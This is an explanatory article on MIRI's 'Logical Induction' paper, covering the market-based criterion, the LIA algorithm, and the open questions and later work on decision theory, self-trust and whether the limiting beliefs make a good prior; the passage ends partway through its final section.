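# The open questions in MIRI's "Logical Induction" paper and the work done on them since

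## What is a logical inductor, and which questions did the paper leave open?

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and for revising those probabilities as computation goes on. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) stated a criterion for doing this well and gave an algorithm that meets it. The five authors wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that works on the theory behind safe AI. Their result is purely theoretical, and they call the algorithm "ultimately impractical".

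### Uncertainty about what follows

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has. For example, someone may know a computer program and its input but be unable to predict what it will print because they have not worked out the result. If they did not know the input, they would also be missing a fact about the world. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, an explainer for mathematicians, uses the example of the digit of pi in position 10^100, which nobody has the computing power to find. Although the digit is not random, a probability of one in ten that it is a 7 seems right.

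Ordinary probability theory does not allow that answer. Under its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and B be "the digit is a 7", and suppose the digit is a 7. Then B is a theorem, and a theorem follows from anything, including A. So a reasoner who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of B, even without having computed any digits. The same argument works for every theorem, so a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must give all of them probability 1.

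Yuan puts the same point in terms of models, the mathematical structures in which a theory's axioms hold. A probability assignment that obeys the usual laws amounts to a probability distribution over models. Because a theorem is true in every model, such a distribution can express doubt only about statements that the axioms leave undecided, and not about a digit of pi.

Garrabrant and colleagues trace this difficulty to I. J. Good in 1950. Some later proposals let the reasoner ignore an implication until somebody proves it. That removes the contradiction, but it gives no guidance on what the probability should be before there is a proof, which is the situation in all the interesting cases.

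### Probabilities as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price for each sentence and must buy or sell at that price. The prices on day n are called P_n, and a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. A program called a deductive process supplies the reasoner with more and more proved sentences of a theory over time. The standard example has, by day n, output every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

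A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares based on past and present prices. On any given day, most shares have not yet paid out, so the definition has to value a trader's holdings early. It uses every assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences that respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved so far. Each assignment gives the trader a possible net worth. A trader exploits the market if these possible net worths, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

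A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. A trader is polynomial-time if its strategy for day n can be computed in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion.

Suppose the market offers a sentence and its negation at 40 cents each. A trader buys one share of both for 80 cents. Exactly one of the two will turn out true, so the pair is worth $1, and the trader gains 20 cents without knowing what the sentence means. The criterion allows a single mispricing like this, but not one that lasts forever, because the trader could then gain 20 cents a day without limit and never risk a loss. So a logical inductor's prices for a sentence and its negation must eventually sum to very nearly $1.

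Some profits can be counted only after a relevant sentence has been proved. For example, a theory may be able to prove that at least one of two sentences is true without being able to prove either one. Ten shares of the first at 20 cents each and ten of the second at 30 cents each cost $5 in total. Once the deductive process outputs "one or the other", the bundle is worth at least $10, even though neither sentence will ever be proved or disproved.

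"Logical Induction" builds on the Dutch book argument of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, which supports ordinary probability theory by showing that anyone who violates its laws will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. This standard is far too strict for real reasoners, because a bookmaker can beat them by knowing a single theorem they don't. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken it in two ways. They limit the bookmaker's computing time, and they count the reasoner as exploitable only if the bookmaker can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited amount.

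Under the weakened version, the price of each sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. The limiting prices, called P_infinity, obey the ordinary laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence (one whose negation the theory can prove). More surprisingly, prices become sensible before the proofs are found. If a fast program can generate a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, however long its proof. And if no efficient method predicts the late digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents well before anyone computes the digit.

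These guarantees apply only in the long run. A logical inductor whose prices on day 23 are all changed to zero is still a logical inductor. The criterion puts no limit on how long the prices may stay bad, which matters for nearly every open question below.

### How the algorithm meets the criterion

The paper's algorithm, LIA, computes prices that none of infinitely many traders can exploit, and it does this by combining the traders into one. It is not obvious that any computable prices could have this property.

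LIA first lists every polynomial-time trader by pairing each program with each polynomial time limit. For each trader and each whole number b, it then makes a copy with a budget of b dollars and scales down the copy's orders whenever they could push its losses beyond b. If the original trader would never have lost that much, the copy trades exactly as the original does.

All these copies go into a single pool, where the copy of the kth trader with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). These weights shrink fast enough that the pool can never lose more than $2. If some trader exploits the market, one of its budgeted copies does too. The pool gets a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited winnings and loses at most $2 on all the other copies, so it also exploits the market. Therefore, if the pool cannot exploit the market's prices, no polynomial-time trader can.

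On day n, LIA searches for prices at which the pool's orders gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out true. The pool's total gain therefore never reaches $1.

The argument that suitable prices exist starts with a rule that raises the price of every sentence the pool would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. If the rule is continuous, a theorem of the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees at least one set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the pool buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, and neither kind of trade can make money. LIA finds a close approximation to these prices by brute-force search.

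Brouwer's theorem requires continuity, so the definition of a trader requires that its orders vary continuously with prices. Without this requirement, a trader could buy shares of the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" whenever the price is under 50 cents and sell them otherwise. The sentence is true whenever the trader buys, so the share is worth more than its price, and false whenever the trader sells, so the share is worthless. No price would make this trader stop. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

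The restriction limits traders only slightly. In the 40-cent example, a continuous trader can buy shares in proportion to the shortfall, so it buys less as the sum of the two prices approaches $1. When the prices sum to 80 cents, it buys a fifth of a share of each sentence and makes 4 cents a day instead of 20, which still adds up to an unlimited sum if the mispricing never ends.

### What the paper left open

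Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. LIA has the first twelve, several of them only in the long run. The thirteenth is that belief in a general law should approach certainty as the reasoner checks every instance. No computable method can have this property if its limiting beliefs also obey the laws of probability, so that question is closed. The other four are the open questions in section 7.4 of the paper: decision rationality, counterpossible questions, old evidence and efficiency.

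This list is from the December 2020 revision. At least decision rationality was on it from the start, since commenters on Yuan's post in September 2016 were already discussing it as part of section 7.4.

Decision rationality, despite its name, is the problem of choosing what to think about. Someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) would want a logical inductor to spend its computation on relevant sentences. LIA can't do this, because it works through its traders in a fixed order regardless of what the user cares about. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a possible solution, which they call speculative, in which a separate program allocates computing time, uses a partly trained inductor to predict which facts are likely to be related, and occasionally trains the inductor further. In the discussion under Yuan's post, the mathematician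 Mike Shulman raised the possibility that, if the limitation is fundamental and not just a defect of LIA, there may be no way to tell in advance which statements are relevant to which others.

In talk slides also titled *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues treat choosing actions separately from choosing what to compute. Their wish list includes focusing computation on questions relevant to decisions, and they discuss the choice of actions later, as a problem of reasoning about impossibilities.

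The paper likewise discusses the choice of actions under counterpossible questions, which are questions about what would hold if something logically impossible were true. If a deterministic program must pick one of three actions, its code and input settle which one it picks, so the statement that it picks either of the others is false in the same way as a wrong claim about pi. To compare the actions, the program still has to work out what would happen if it took each one. If it can read its own code, it may be able to prove that it will not take a particular action, and then anything follows from assuming that it does.

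Mathematicians reason informally about what would follow if a theorem were false. In 1993 they would have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular, which is a sensible answer. Now that the theorem has been proved, its falsehood logically implies every statement, including that 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor to give reasonable answers while a proof is still far off, because its prices must still give some probability to the theorem being false, but they can't guarantee this. The price of a refutable sentence approaches zero, and calculating a probability conditional on that sentence requires dividing by that price.

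The problem of old evidence comes from the philosophy of science. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's equations do not predict. When general relativity explained the drift, physicists took this as strong support for the theory. Yet under Bayes' theorem, evidence that is already known seems unable to support a theory. The probability of a theory T given evidence e is Pr(e|T) × Pr(T) / Pr(e). If e is already certain, Pr(e|T) and Pr(e) both equal 1, so the probability of T does not change.

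Logical uncertainty suggests a way out, and the philosopher David Corfield worked through an example under Yuan's post. Someone has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. The person already knew the ring's area, but not that the formula agrees with it. If there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and would pass this test anyway, their confidence should rise to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

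Garrabrant and colleagues claim a weak solution along related lines, because a logical inductor gets better over time at finding patterns in data it already has. They think a strong solution would explain how to generate new scientific theories by algorithm. LIA offers only brute force for this, since it runs through every possible polynomial-time trader. Generating theories is a much more demanding goal than solving the original puzzle, which was how to give a theory credit once somebody has thought of it.

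The last of the four open questions is efficiency. "Logical Induction" proposes an experiment on it but reports no results. The experiment would use standard approximation methods to find roughly stable prices for a collection of very fast traders in a narrow domain, then test whether the prices come to respect logical patterns.

Three further questions arise outside section 7.4. One concerns self-trust, which means expecting one's later beliefs to be accurate and deferring to them now. "Logical Induction" proves that logical inductors have a form of self-trust, but in section 7.1 it sets the wider subject aside as "worthy of a full paper in its own right".

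Section 7.3 discusses reasoning about mathematics and observations together. The framework doesn't require sentences to be mathematical, so one market could price both sentences about the pixels of a webcam image and sentences about the whole numbers. "Logical Induction" leaves developing this idea to future work.

The remaining question comes from section 4.6, which concerns the limiting beliefs, P_infinity. P_infinity gives positive probability to every sentence that the theory cannot refute. It also strictly dominates the universal semimeasure, Ray Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor, which does as well as any computable predictor up to a constant. Domination means that P_infinity gives every finite string of observations at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the semimeasure gives it. The domination is strict because, for any factor, P_infinity gives some string a probability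 more than that many times the semimeasure's. That makes P_infinity a natural candidate for a prior, the set of beliefs an agent holds before it has observed anything. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_infinity dominates the semimeasure in this way, but a good predictor of sequences is not necessarily a good starting point for an agent that has to act.

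## Can a logical inductor guide an agent's choices, including about acts it will not take?

The obvious way for an agent to compare its options with a logical inductor is to use conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a good outcome given that it takes the first option. All but one of these conditions will turn out false, so the comparison depends heavily on how the inductor's market prices outcomes under a false condition.

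### Conditional prices

Garrabrant and colleagues define the probability of A given B in the usual way, as the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, but they set it to 1 whenever the price of "A and B" is at least that of B, including when B's price is zero. They need this cap because the market's prices may not yet reflect how "and" works for a particular pair of sentences. In their example, the prices on day 17 are 0.12 for "A and B" and 0.01 for B, so the conditional probability would be 1,200% without the cap.

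A trader can bet at these conditional prices by combining two ordinary trades. Suppose B costs 40 cents and "A and B" costs 10 cents, so the probability of A given B is 25%. The trader buys one share of "A and B" and covers the cost by selling a quarter of a share of B. If B is false, both shares pay nothing and the trader breaks even. If B is true, the trader gains 75 cents when A is true and loses 25 cents when A is false, the same as if they had bought A at 25 cents.

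Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence B gives a logical inductor for the theory with B added as an axiom. A trader that could exploit the conditional prices could also exploit the original ones by making conditional bets. The result also holds when the list of conditions keeps growing. Conditioning an inductor for an empty theory on the Peano axioms therefore gives an inductor for arithmetic.

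This theorem is useful only if B is consistent with the theory. If the theory refutes B, adding B makes it inconsistent, and at some point no assignment of "true" and "false" fits all the sentences proved so far. The criterion uses only assignments that fit those sentences to value a trader's holdings, so from that day on there are no values to count. No trader can then exploit any prices, so even absurd conditional prices meet the criterion.

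The question about Fermat's last theorem is of this kind, so closure under conditioning doesn't constrain a logical inductor's answer to it. *Counterfactual Induction*, a later online post, adds that the price of a refutable sentence can fall very low long before anyone refutes it, which makes probabilities conditional on that sentence easy to manipulate. If B costs a hundredth of a cent, a trader can move the probability of A given B from 0 to 1 by raising the price of "A and B" by a hundredth of a cent.

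### The 5-and-10 problem

An agent that relies on a logical inductor's conditional prices can end up choosing badly forever. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant 2017) shows this with a very simple choice. Each day an agent takes either 5 or 10, and its utility is that number divided by 10. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected utility given each act. It takes 5 if the estimate for 5 is higher and takes 10 otherwise. Such an agent can end up taking 5 every day, though one would expect it to learn to take 10.

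Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor with which the agent learns to take 5. The construction resembles LIA, but one trader starts with most of the money. This trader makes conditional bets that hold the expected utility given 5 at about 0.5, which is correct, and the expected utility given 10 at about 0, when it should be 1. The agent therefore takes 5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets about 5 were accurate and its bets about 10 are void when the agent does not take 10. It still has all its money to make the same bets the next day, and no other trader is rich enough to correct the prices.

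The construction shows that some logical inductors fail in this way, but not how typical the failure is. The commenter William_S asked whether the rich trader was representative of the real difficulty. The researcher Sam Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so one often has to consider the worst case. Eisenstat expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but called the question difficult.

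Eisenstat also pointed out that this example can be repaired. The statement "if the agent takes 10, its utility is 1" has a short proof. If the inductor gives probability 1 to everything already proved and keeps its prices consistent with the rules for "and", "or" and "not", the expected utility given 10 has to be 1, and the trader can't change it. However, the reason for using a logical inductor is to handle decisions where such proofs are out of reach and the agent has to generalise from experience. Eisenstat thought those decisions would require new ideas.

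### Exploration and its costs

William_S suggested funding traders to bet on every act, so that the market would always give each act some minimum probability. Eisenstat pointed out that the rich trader would lose no money from this, because its bets about 10 are void unless the agent sometimes actually takes 10.

Garrabrant considers an agent that takes 10 whenever the market's probability that it will take 10 falls below a small threshold ε, and does the same for 5. The market can then never give either act a probability near zero. Bets about 10 therefore sometimes count, the rich trader loses money on them, and the agent converges to taking 10 on all but a fraction ε of days.

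An agent that explores sometimes takes acts it believes to be bad, and over many decisions this may well cause a disaster. Garrabrant sees a larger problem, which is that the agent can now take the same act either deliberately or by exploring. Others may be able to predict the deliberate choice but not the exploratory one, and then trying an act out is a poor guide to what would happen if the agent chose it deliberately.

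Garrabrant's example changes the utility to (act + 100 × the market's probability that the agent takes 5) / 1000. The agent gains a little by taking 10 and a lot if the market assigns a high probability to it taking 5. This is close to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected you to leave a smaller sum on the table. Here the predictor is the market that the agent consults.

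If the agent settled on 5, the market's probability that it takes 5 would approach 1, and the agent's utility would be about 0.105. If it settles on 10, its utility is about 0.010. The exploring agent settles on 10. Suppose it has been taking 5 on 99% of days, so that the market's probability of 5 is 0.99. On a normal day it takes 5 and gets (5 + 99) / 1000, or 0.104. On a day when it explores, it takes 10 and gets 0.109, because the market's probability of 5 is still 0.99. Taking 10 looks better by 0.005 whatever the probability, so the agent switches to 10. The market's probability of 5 then falls, and the large reward disappears.

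Philosophers who judge a choice only by what it causes would defend the agent, since each day's prediction is fixed before it acts, but the agent still ends up with about a tenth of what it could have had. Garrabrant describes the same result in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it, the agent does better when it defects to explore, because the opponent can't foresee those defections. The agent therefore learns to defect, which the opponent learns to expect.

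### Giving untaken acts no value

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the question of what an untaken act is worth. Their motivating example offers an agent two options. One pays 1/2 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would know which one it was about to pick and would then want the other, so no agent can be both optimal and fully informed.

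In their theory, an agent faces an endless series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 for each. In each round, the agent picks an option and estimates its reward. The theory doesn't specify what rewards the other options would have given. The agent draws on a set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit, and each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it.

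A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, meets two conditions. First, its reward estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, it has good grounds for ignoring any hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. To have such grounds, the agent must have followed the hypothesis's recommendations in a set of test rounds, and the running total of actual reward minus predicted reward over those rounds must fall without limit.

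In the 5-and-10 problem, one hypothesis recommends taking 10 and promises a reward of 1. Taking 10 always yields that reward, so the hypothesis's record can't fall below zero, and the agent may reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate must be at least 1. Because the agent may not overestimate on average, it must earn 1 on average, which it can do only by taking 10 almost always. The rich trader's trick doesn't work here because a hypothesis can't make 10 look worse. It can only promise more for the action it recommends, and the agent then tries that action.

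Oesterheld and colleagues prove in general that if the agent can efficiently identify an option that guarantees at least a certain amount, it earns at least that amount on average. They also prove that BRIAs are computable, by running an auction among the hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The winner chooses the agent's act, pays its bid and collects the reward. All hypotheses also receive small allowances. The total handed out per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so a bankrupt one can always bid again later. The procedure takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses themselves.

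How well a BRIA does against a predictor depends on how good the predictor is. If a perfect predictor replaced the market in Garrabrant's Newcomb-like example, taking 5 would always give a reward of 0.105, and the theorem would guarantee the agent that average. The original predictor is no stronger than the agent and may not foresee a test of 5, so taking 5 guarantees only 0.005. Taking 10 guarantees 0.010, and the theorem guarantees the agent no more than that.

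Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs playing a game against each other can reach almost any outcome in which both do better than they could guarantee for themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes near-constant cooperation, whereas several standard learning methods always end in defection. But the theorem shows only that some pairs of BRIAs cooperate, and other pairs may not.

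In exchange, a BRIA gives up probabilities for mathematical sentences, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could restore the coherence of logical inductors. The theory cannot answer counterpossible questions, because it assigns no value to anything that did not happen. Exploration also remains dangerous, because the agent must keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward, however harmful its advice. The theory ignores lasting harm, since it counts only the current round's reward.

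### Measuring impossibility by length of proof

*Counterfactual Induction* keeps the market but changes what shares in an impossible world are worth. Suppose A can be refuted, but only by a very long proof. The value of a sentence in "the world where A is true" depends on how short a proof can derive a contradiction from A and the sentence together. If refuting A takes a million symbols, and deriving a contradiction from A and the sentence takes a thousand, the sentence is worth at most about a thousandth of a dollar.

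This seems to give the right answer in the 5-and-10 problem. "The agent takes 10 and its utility is 0" contradicts the definition of the utility in a few steps, but refuting "the agent takes 10" requires working out what the whole market does. So in the world where the agent takes 10, a utility of 0 would have a value near zero.

The drawback is that these values are not probabilities. The post describes four events, exactly one of which happens, where every group of one, two or three of them has a value of about 1/2. If the market's prices were probabilities, a trader could buy one share in each event for $1 in total, and the four shares would be worth $2. The market therefore needs looser prices, which let the values of exclusive events add up to more than the value of "one of them happens". It is also unclear whether suitable values always exist. The post lists five conditions on them,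 the fifth being that the value of "A or B" is never more than the value of A plus the value of B. Its author could show that the first four are compatible, but could not show that all five are.

### A bit the predictor does not know

Garrabrant's second obstacle would remain even with a perfect predictor. Here the predictor is far more powerful than the agent and can predict when the agent will explore. But each day a random bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, is available to the agent but not to the predictor. The agent again takes 5 or 10 and gets that number divided by 1000. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets up to 0.1, in proportion to the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken 5 had the bit been 0.

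When the bit is 0, the prediction has no effect on the agent's reward, so the agent takes 10. When the bit is 1, the prediction does affect the reward, but it is about what the agent would do if the bit were 0, so the agent again takes 10. It always gets 0.010. If it took 5 when the bit was 0 and 10 when the bit was 1, it would get 0.005 half the time and 0.110 the other half, an average of 0.0575.

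Garrabrant argues that such situations are common. Someone with no secret may still refuse to answer questions, even though this hurts them socially, so that refusing reveals nothing when they do have one. Poker players face the same problem. Stability is also a concern, because before learning the bit the agent would want to bind itself to the better policy or rewrite itself as an agent that follows it.

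The criterion for bounded inductive rationality rules out the better policy here. Suppose a BRIA that can see the bit almost always took 5 when the bit was 0. A hypothesis that recommends 10 in those rounds and promises 0.010 would always yield the promised reward. So would one that recommends 10 when the bit is 1 and promises just under 0.110. The agent's estimates would have to match both promises, for an average of nearly 0.060. Its rewards would average only 0.0575, so it would be overestimating, which the criterion forbids.

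An updateless agent, which chooses its whole policy from its prior beliefs, would have no difficulty choosing the better policy, because that policy is worth more before the bit is known. But Garrabrant did not know how to combine updatelessness with logical uncertainty, because a logical inductor has no prior to go back to as a Bayesian reasoner does, and it is hard to say what could serve as one.

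In *UDT1.01*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor (2024) set out to adapt updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power. Diffractor planned ten posts and promised an algorithm in the eighth. By late 2025, the index listed five posts.

The fourth post, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)*, is about which earlier self an agent should defer to. The earliest self could commit to everything in advance, but it knows the least and can't plan for things it has not imagined. Diffractor proposes deferring to the most recent self that could still have made the commitment and had not yet seen how things turned out. For the ordinary effects of an act on the future, that is the present self. For effects on situations that did not come about, it is the last self that did not know which situation would arise. In Garrabrant's example, this is the agent just before it learns the bit. From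 that standpoint, taking 5 when the bit is 0 loses 0.005 in half the cases and gains 0.1 in the other half. The present self can still override an old commitment if the ordinary effects of an act prove far more important than its earlier self expected.

Diffractor also reduces how much the agent has to keep track of. An earlier self can record only how each later act changes that earlier self's expected utility, instead of how each act in each situation affects every other situation. With two possible observations at each step, two acts and twenty steps, this cuts the record from about two trillion numbers to about two million. The record still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Grouping similar situations could make it much smaller, but Diffractor did not know a principled way to do this.

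To supply these estimates, a logical inductor would need early prices that cover an exponentially large number of later situations. Diffractor developed a way for an inductor to hold implicit beliefs about these situations that the agent can look up afterwards, but reported that this "wasn't quite enough to let me plug a logical inductor into UDT1.01".

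## How far can a logical inductor trust its later beliefs, and do its final beliefs make a good prior?

If someone is sure that tomorrow's evidence will convince them that Miss Scarlet was the murderer, they should already believe it today. Ordinary probability theory guarantees this, because today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by the chance of each. But the guarantee covers only changes that come from new observations. A logical inductor's prices also change as it computes for longer, so Garrabrant and colleagues had to prove separately that it has a similar property.

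### Deferring to later prices

The simplest such result in "Logical Induction" is called "no expected net update". It applies to any list of sentences that a fast program can generate, with a later day f(n) chosen for each day n. On day n, the inductor has a price for the nth sentence and an expectation of that sentence's price on day f(n). The difference between the two approaches zero as n grows.

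A trader could profit if this failed. Suppose a sentence costs 60 cents today but the market's expectation of its later price is 80 cents. The trader buys a share of the sentence for 60 cents and sells, for 80 cents, a bundle of shares that will pay the sentence's later price. On day f(n) it sells its share at that price, which covers what it owes on the bundle, and keeps the 20-cent difference.

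Agreement on average is a weak form of trust, because an inductor could have it and still expect its high later probabilities to be mistaken. A second theorem rules this out. Roughly, if an inductor conditions on its later probability for a sentence being above 95%, its present probability for the sentence becomes at least 95%, even if it was low before conditioning.

The exact theorem replaces the condition "the later price is above p" with a weight. The weight is 0 for later prices up to p, rises in a straight line over a narrow interval just above p, and is 1 from there on. Write 1(φ) for a quantity that is 1 if the sentence φ is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem is then

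E_n[1(φ) × weight] ≳ p × E_n[weight],

where E_n is the inductor's expectation on day n and ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows.

The gradual weight matters because of sentences like "on day f(n), my price will be below 50 cents". This sentence is false if the later price is 50 cents or more, so an inductor that conditions on such a price should give it probability 0. A theorem with a sharp threshold would instead require at least 50%. The left side of the formula would then be 0, while the right side would be about 0.25, because the inductor gives the later price about a 50% chance of reaching 50 cents.

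With the gradual weight, both sides are close to 0. The later price settles so near the 50-cent threshold that no efficient trader can predict whether it will land above or below, and the weight is almost 0 at prices that close to the threshold. So the inductor defers to its later beliefs in ordinary cases but can still expect to outperform them on a paradox.

These results are asymptotic, like a logical inductor's other guarantees, and they concern efficiently generated lists of sentences. For a single sentence such as Goldbach's conjecture, they guarantee only that the present price and the expected later price eventually agree, which follows anyway once both have converged.

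### Trusting other agents, and the limit

Trusting someone's beliefs is also different from trusting their choices. In the hidden-bit problem described above, the agent wants to bind its later self to a different policy even if it trusts everything its later self will believe.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport studied how agents choose their successors and proved that an agent using the original version of updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to modify itself. Their proof assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an online draft, tries to replace that assumption with a single condition on the agent's inductor. It also lets another of the theorem's assumptions fail by an amount that averages out to zero as the agent learns.

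More recent work examines when one reasoner should trust another. In *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile for the MATS research programme, Demski describes a model with two logical inductors, one for human scientific and philosophical progress and one for AI progress. A good track record may not be enough for trust here because, as Demski points out, intelligent agents can break otherwise robust empirical patterns. *what comes with cheap math*, a post about a similar programme, adds the aim of modelling when self-improving AI systems will turn out well or badly.

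The self-trust theorems do not answer Demski's question. The trader in the example above made its profit by selling the sentence later in the same market. If the two prices belong to different inductors, the trader cannot do this, so nothing forces the first market's price towards the second's.

An inductor may not even be able to defer to its own final beliefs. A program can compute the prices on day f(n), however distant that day is, but it can't compute the limiting prices. Garrabrant (2016), in *Logical Inductors that trust their limits*, asked whether some inductor for Peano arithmetic meets two conditions for every sentence: Peano arithmetic can prove that the sentence's price converges to a number between 0 and 1, and the price on day n approaches the inductor's expectation of that number.

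The obstacle is that the proof that prices converge relies on the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. One fix is to add a rule that sets every price to zero forever if a contradiction turns up. The rule will never apply, but it lets Peano arithmetic prove that a limit exists whether or not a contradiction turns up.

This modified inductor has the first property and lacks the second. The price of a trivial truth such as "0 = 0" tends to 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the limit is 1 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The inductor's expectation of the limit therefore tends to its probability that arithmetic is consistent, which stays below 1.

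A commenter proposed that when an inductor finds a contradiction, it should instead continue with an arbitrary consistent set of sentences. The argument required that, for each day with finitely many exceptions, Peano arithmetic could prove that the price on that day was already close to its limit. The commenter later marked that step as false and thought the construction was probably broken.

### The case for P_infinity as a prior

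A prior should leave room for whatever the agent might later learn. P_infinity, the set of limiting prices, does this by giving a positive probability to every sentence that the theory leaves undecided. To see why, suppose a trader starts with $1. It spends 50 cents on one share of such a sentence when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when the price falls below 25 cents, and so on. If the price went to zero, the trader would accumulate unlimited shares for at most $1. Because the theory never refutes the sentence, it would always remain possible that each share is worth $1, so the trader would exploit the market.

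Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the limiting probability of any sentence the theory cannot refute. If the shortest program that prints the sentence is k bits long, that probability is at least a fixed positive constant times 2^(−k). They call this an Occam bound, after the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence.

P_infinity also gives a positive probability to all the sentences in an infinite list being true together, provided that a program can generate the list and the whole list is consistent with the inductor's theory. This matters for theories such as ZFC, the standard theory of sets, which has infinitely many axioms. A reasoner that treated those axioms as independent coin tosses would give probability zero to their all being true.

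That is also why P_infinity strictly dominates the universal semimeasure. A program can approximate the semimeasure from below. If the semimeasure gave positive probability to the complete and consistent extensions of Peano arithmetic, a program that tosses coins could produce one of them with positive probability, which is known to be impossible. So the semimeasure gives them probability zero, while P_infinity gives them positive probability.

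Domination becomes easier to interpret in terms of log loss, a standard penalty for predictions. A predictor that gave probability q to what actually happened loses log2(1/q) bits, so it loses 1 bit for a probability of one half and 2 bits for a quarter. Write M for the semimeasure and σ for any finite string of observations. Taking logarithms of the condition for domination, P_infinity(σ) > C × M(σ), gives

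loss of P_infinity on σ < loss of M on σ + log2(1/C).

If C were 2^(−20), P_infinity's total loss would be less than 20 bits above M's, however long the string. Over a million observations, that averages less than 0.00002 bits per observation. But the theorem gives no value for C, and the extra loss need not be spread evenly. Almost all of it could fall on a single crucial observation, to which P_infinity would then give a probability about a million times lower than M did.

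### What P_infinity cannot know

No agent can start from P_infinity, because a program can only approximate it and cannot compute how close the approximation is. P_infinity also depends on which logical inductor produces it. Two inductors for the same theory must agree in the limit on everything the theory proves or refutes, but they may assign different probabilities to undecided sentences. Solomonoff's predictor has a similar weakness, since it depends on the choice of a universal computer.

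A third objection is that a logical inductor stays uncertain, even in the limit, about generalisations that are true but unprovable. Consistency is an example. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. For large n, an inductor for Peano arithmetic assigns probability near 1 by day n to the claim that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer. The same holds for ZFC, provided ZFC is consistent. But the inductor's limiting probability that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction of any length is strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms can neither prove nor refute that claim.

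One possible repair, requiring certainty in the limit about every true generalisation whose instances a computer can check, can lead to errors about more complex sentences. Logicians call generalisations of this kind, true or false, Π1 sentences, and Goldbach's conjecture is one. A Π2 sentence, such as "for every number, there is a larger pair of twin primes", has one more layer. If it is false, no finite search is sure to reveal that. MIRI's *New report* (2014) presents a theorem that Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up after a workshop in July 2013. If computable beliefs converge to certainty on all true Π1 sentences and satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, they must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences.

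This must happen because of the standard result that no program can sort all Π2 sentences into true and false, even if it may change each guess finitely many times before settling. If a Π2 sentence is false, some number is a counterexample. The statement that it is one is a true Π1 sentence, so it gets probability 1 in the limit and the Π2 sentence gets 0. If every true Π2 sentence had a limiting probability of at least 1%, a program could watch each sentence's probability and guess "true" whenever it was above half a percent. Every guess would eventually settle on the right answer, contradicting the standard result. Some true Π2 sentences must therefore end up below 1%, and the same argument works for any other threshold.

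P_infinity, by contrast, stays uncertain about unprovable Π1 sentences, but it gives every true sentence of arithmetic a probability above zero. This seems better for a prior, because an agent can add certainty later by conditioning, but can't raise a probability of zero that way. For example, conditioning on the consistency of Peano arithmetic gives a logical inductor for the stronger theory, which is in turn uncertain whether that theory is consistent.

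### A prior that has not learned too much

An updateless agent needs a prior that does not already include the facts it will later learn, and P_infinity includes every theorem.

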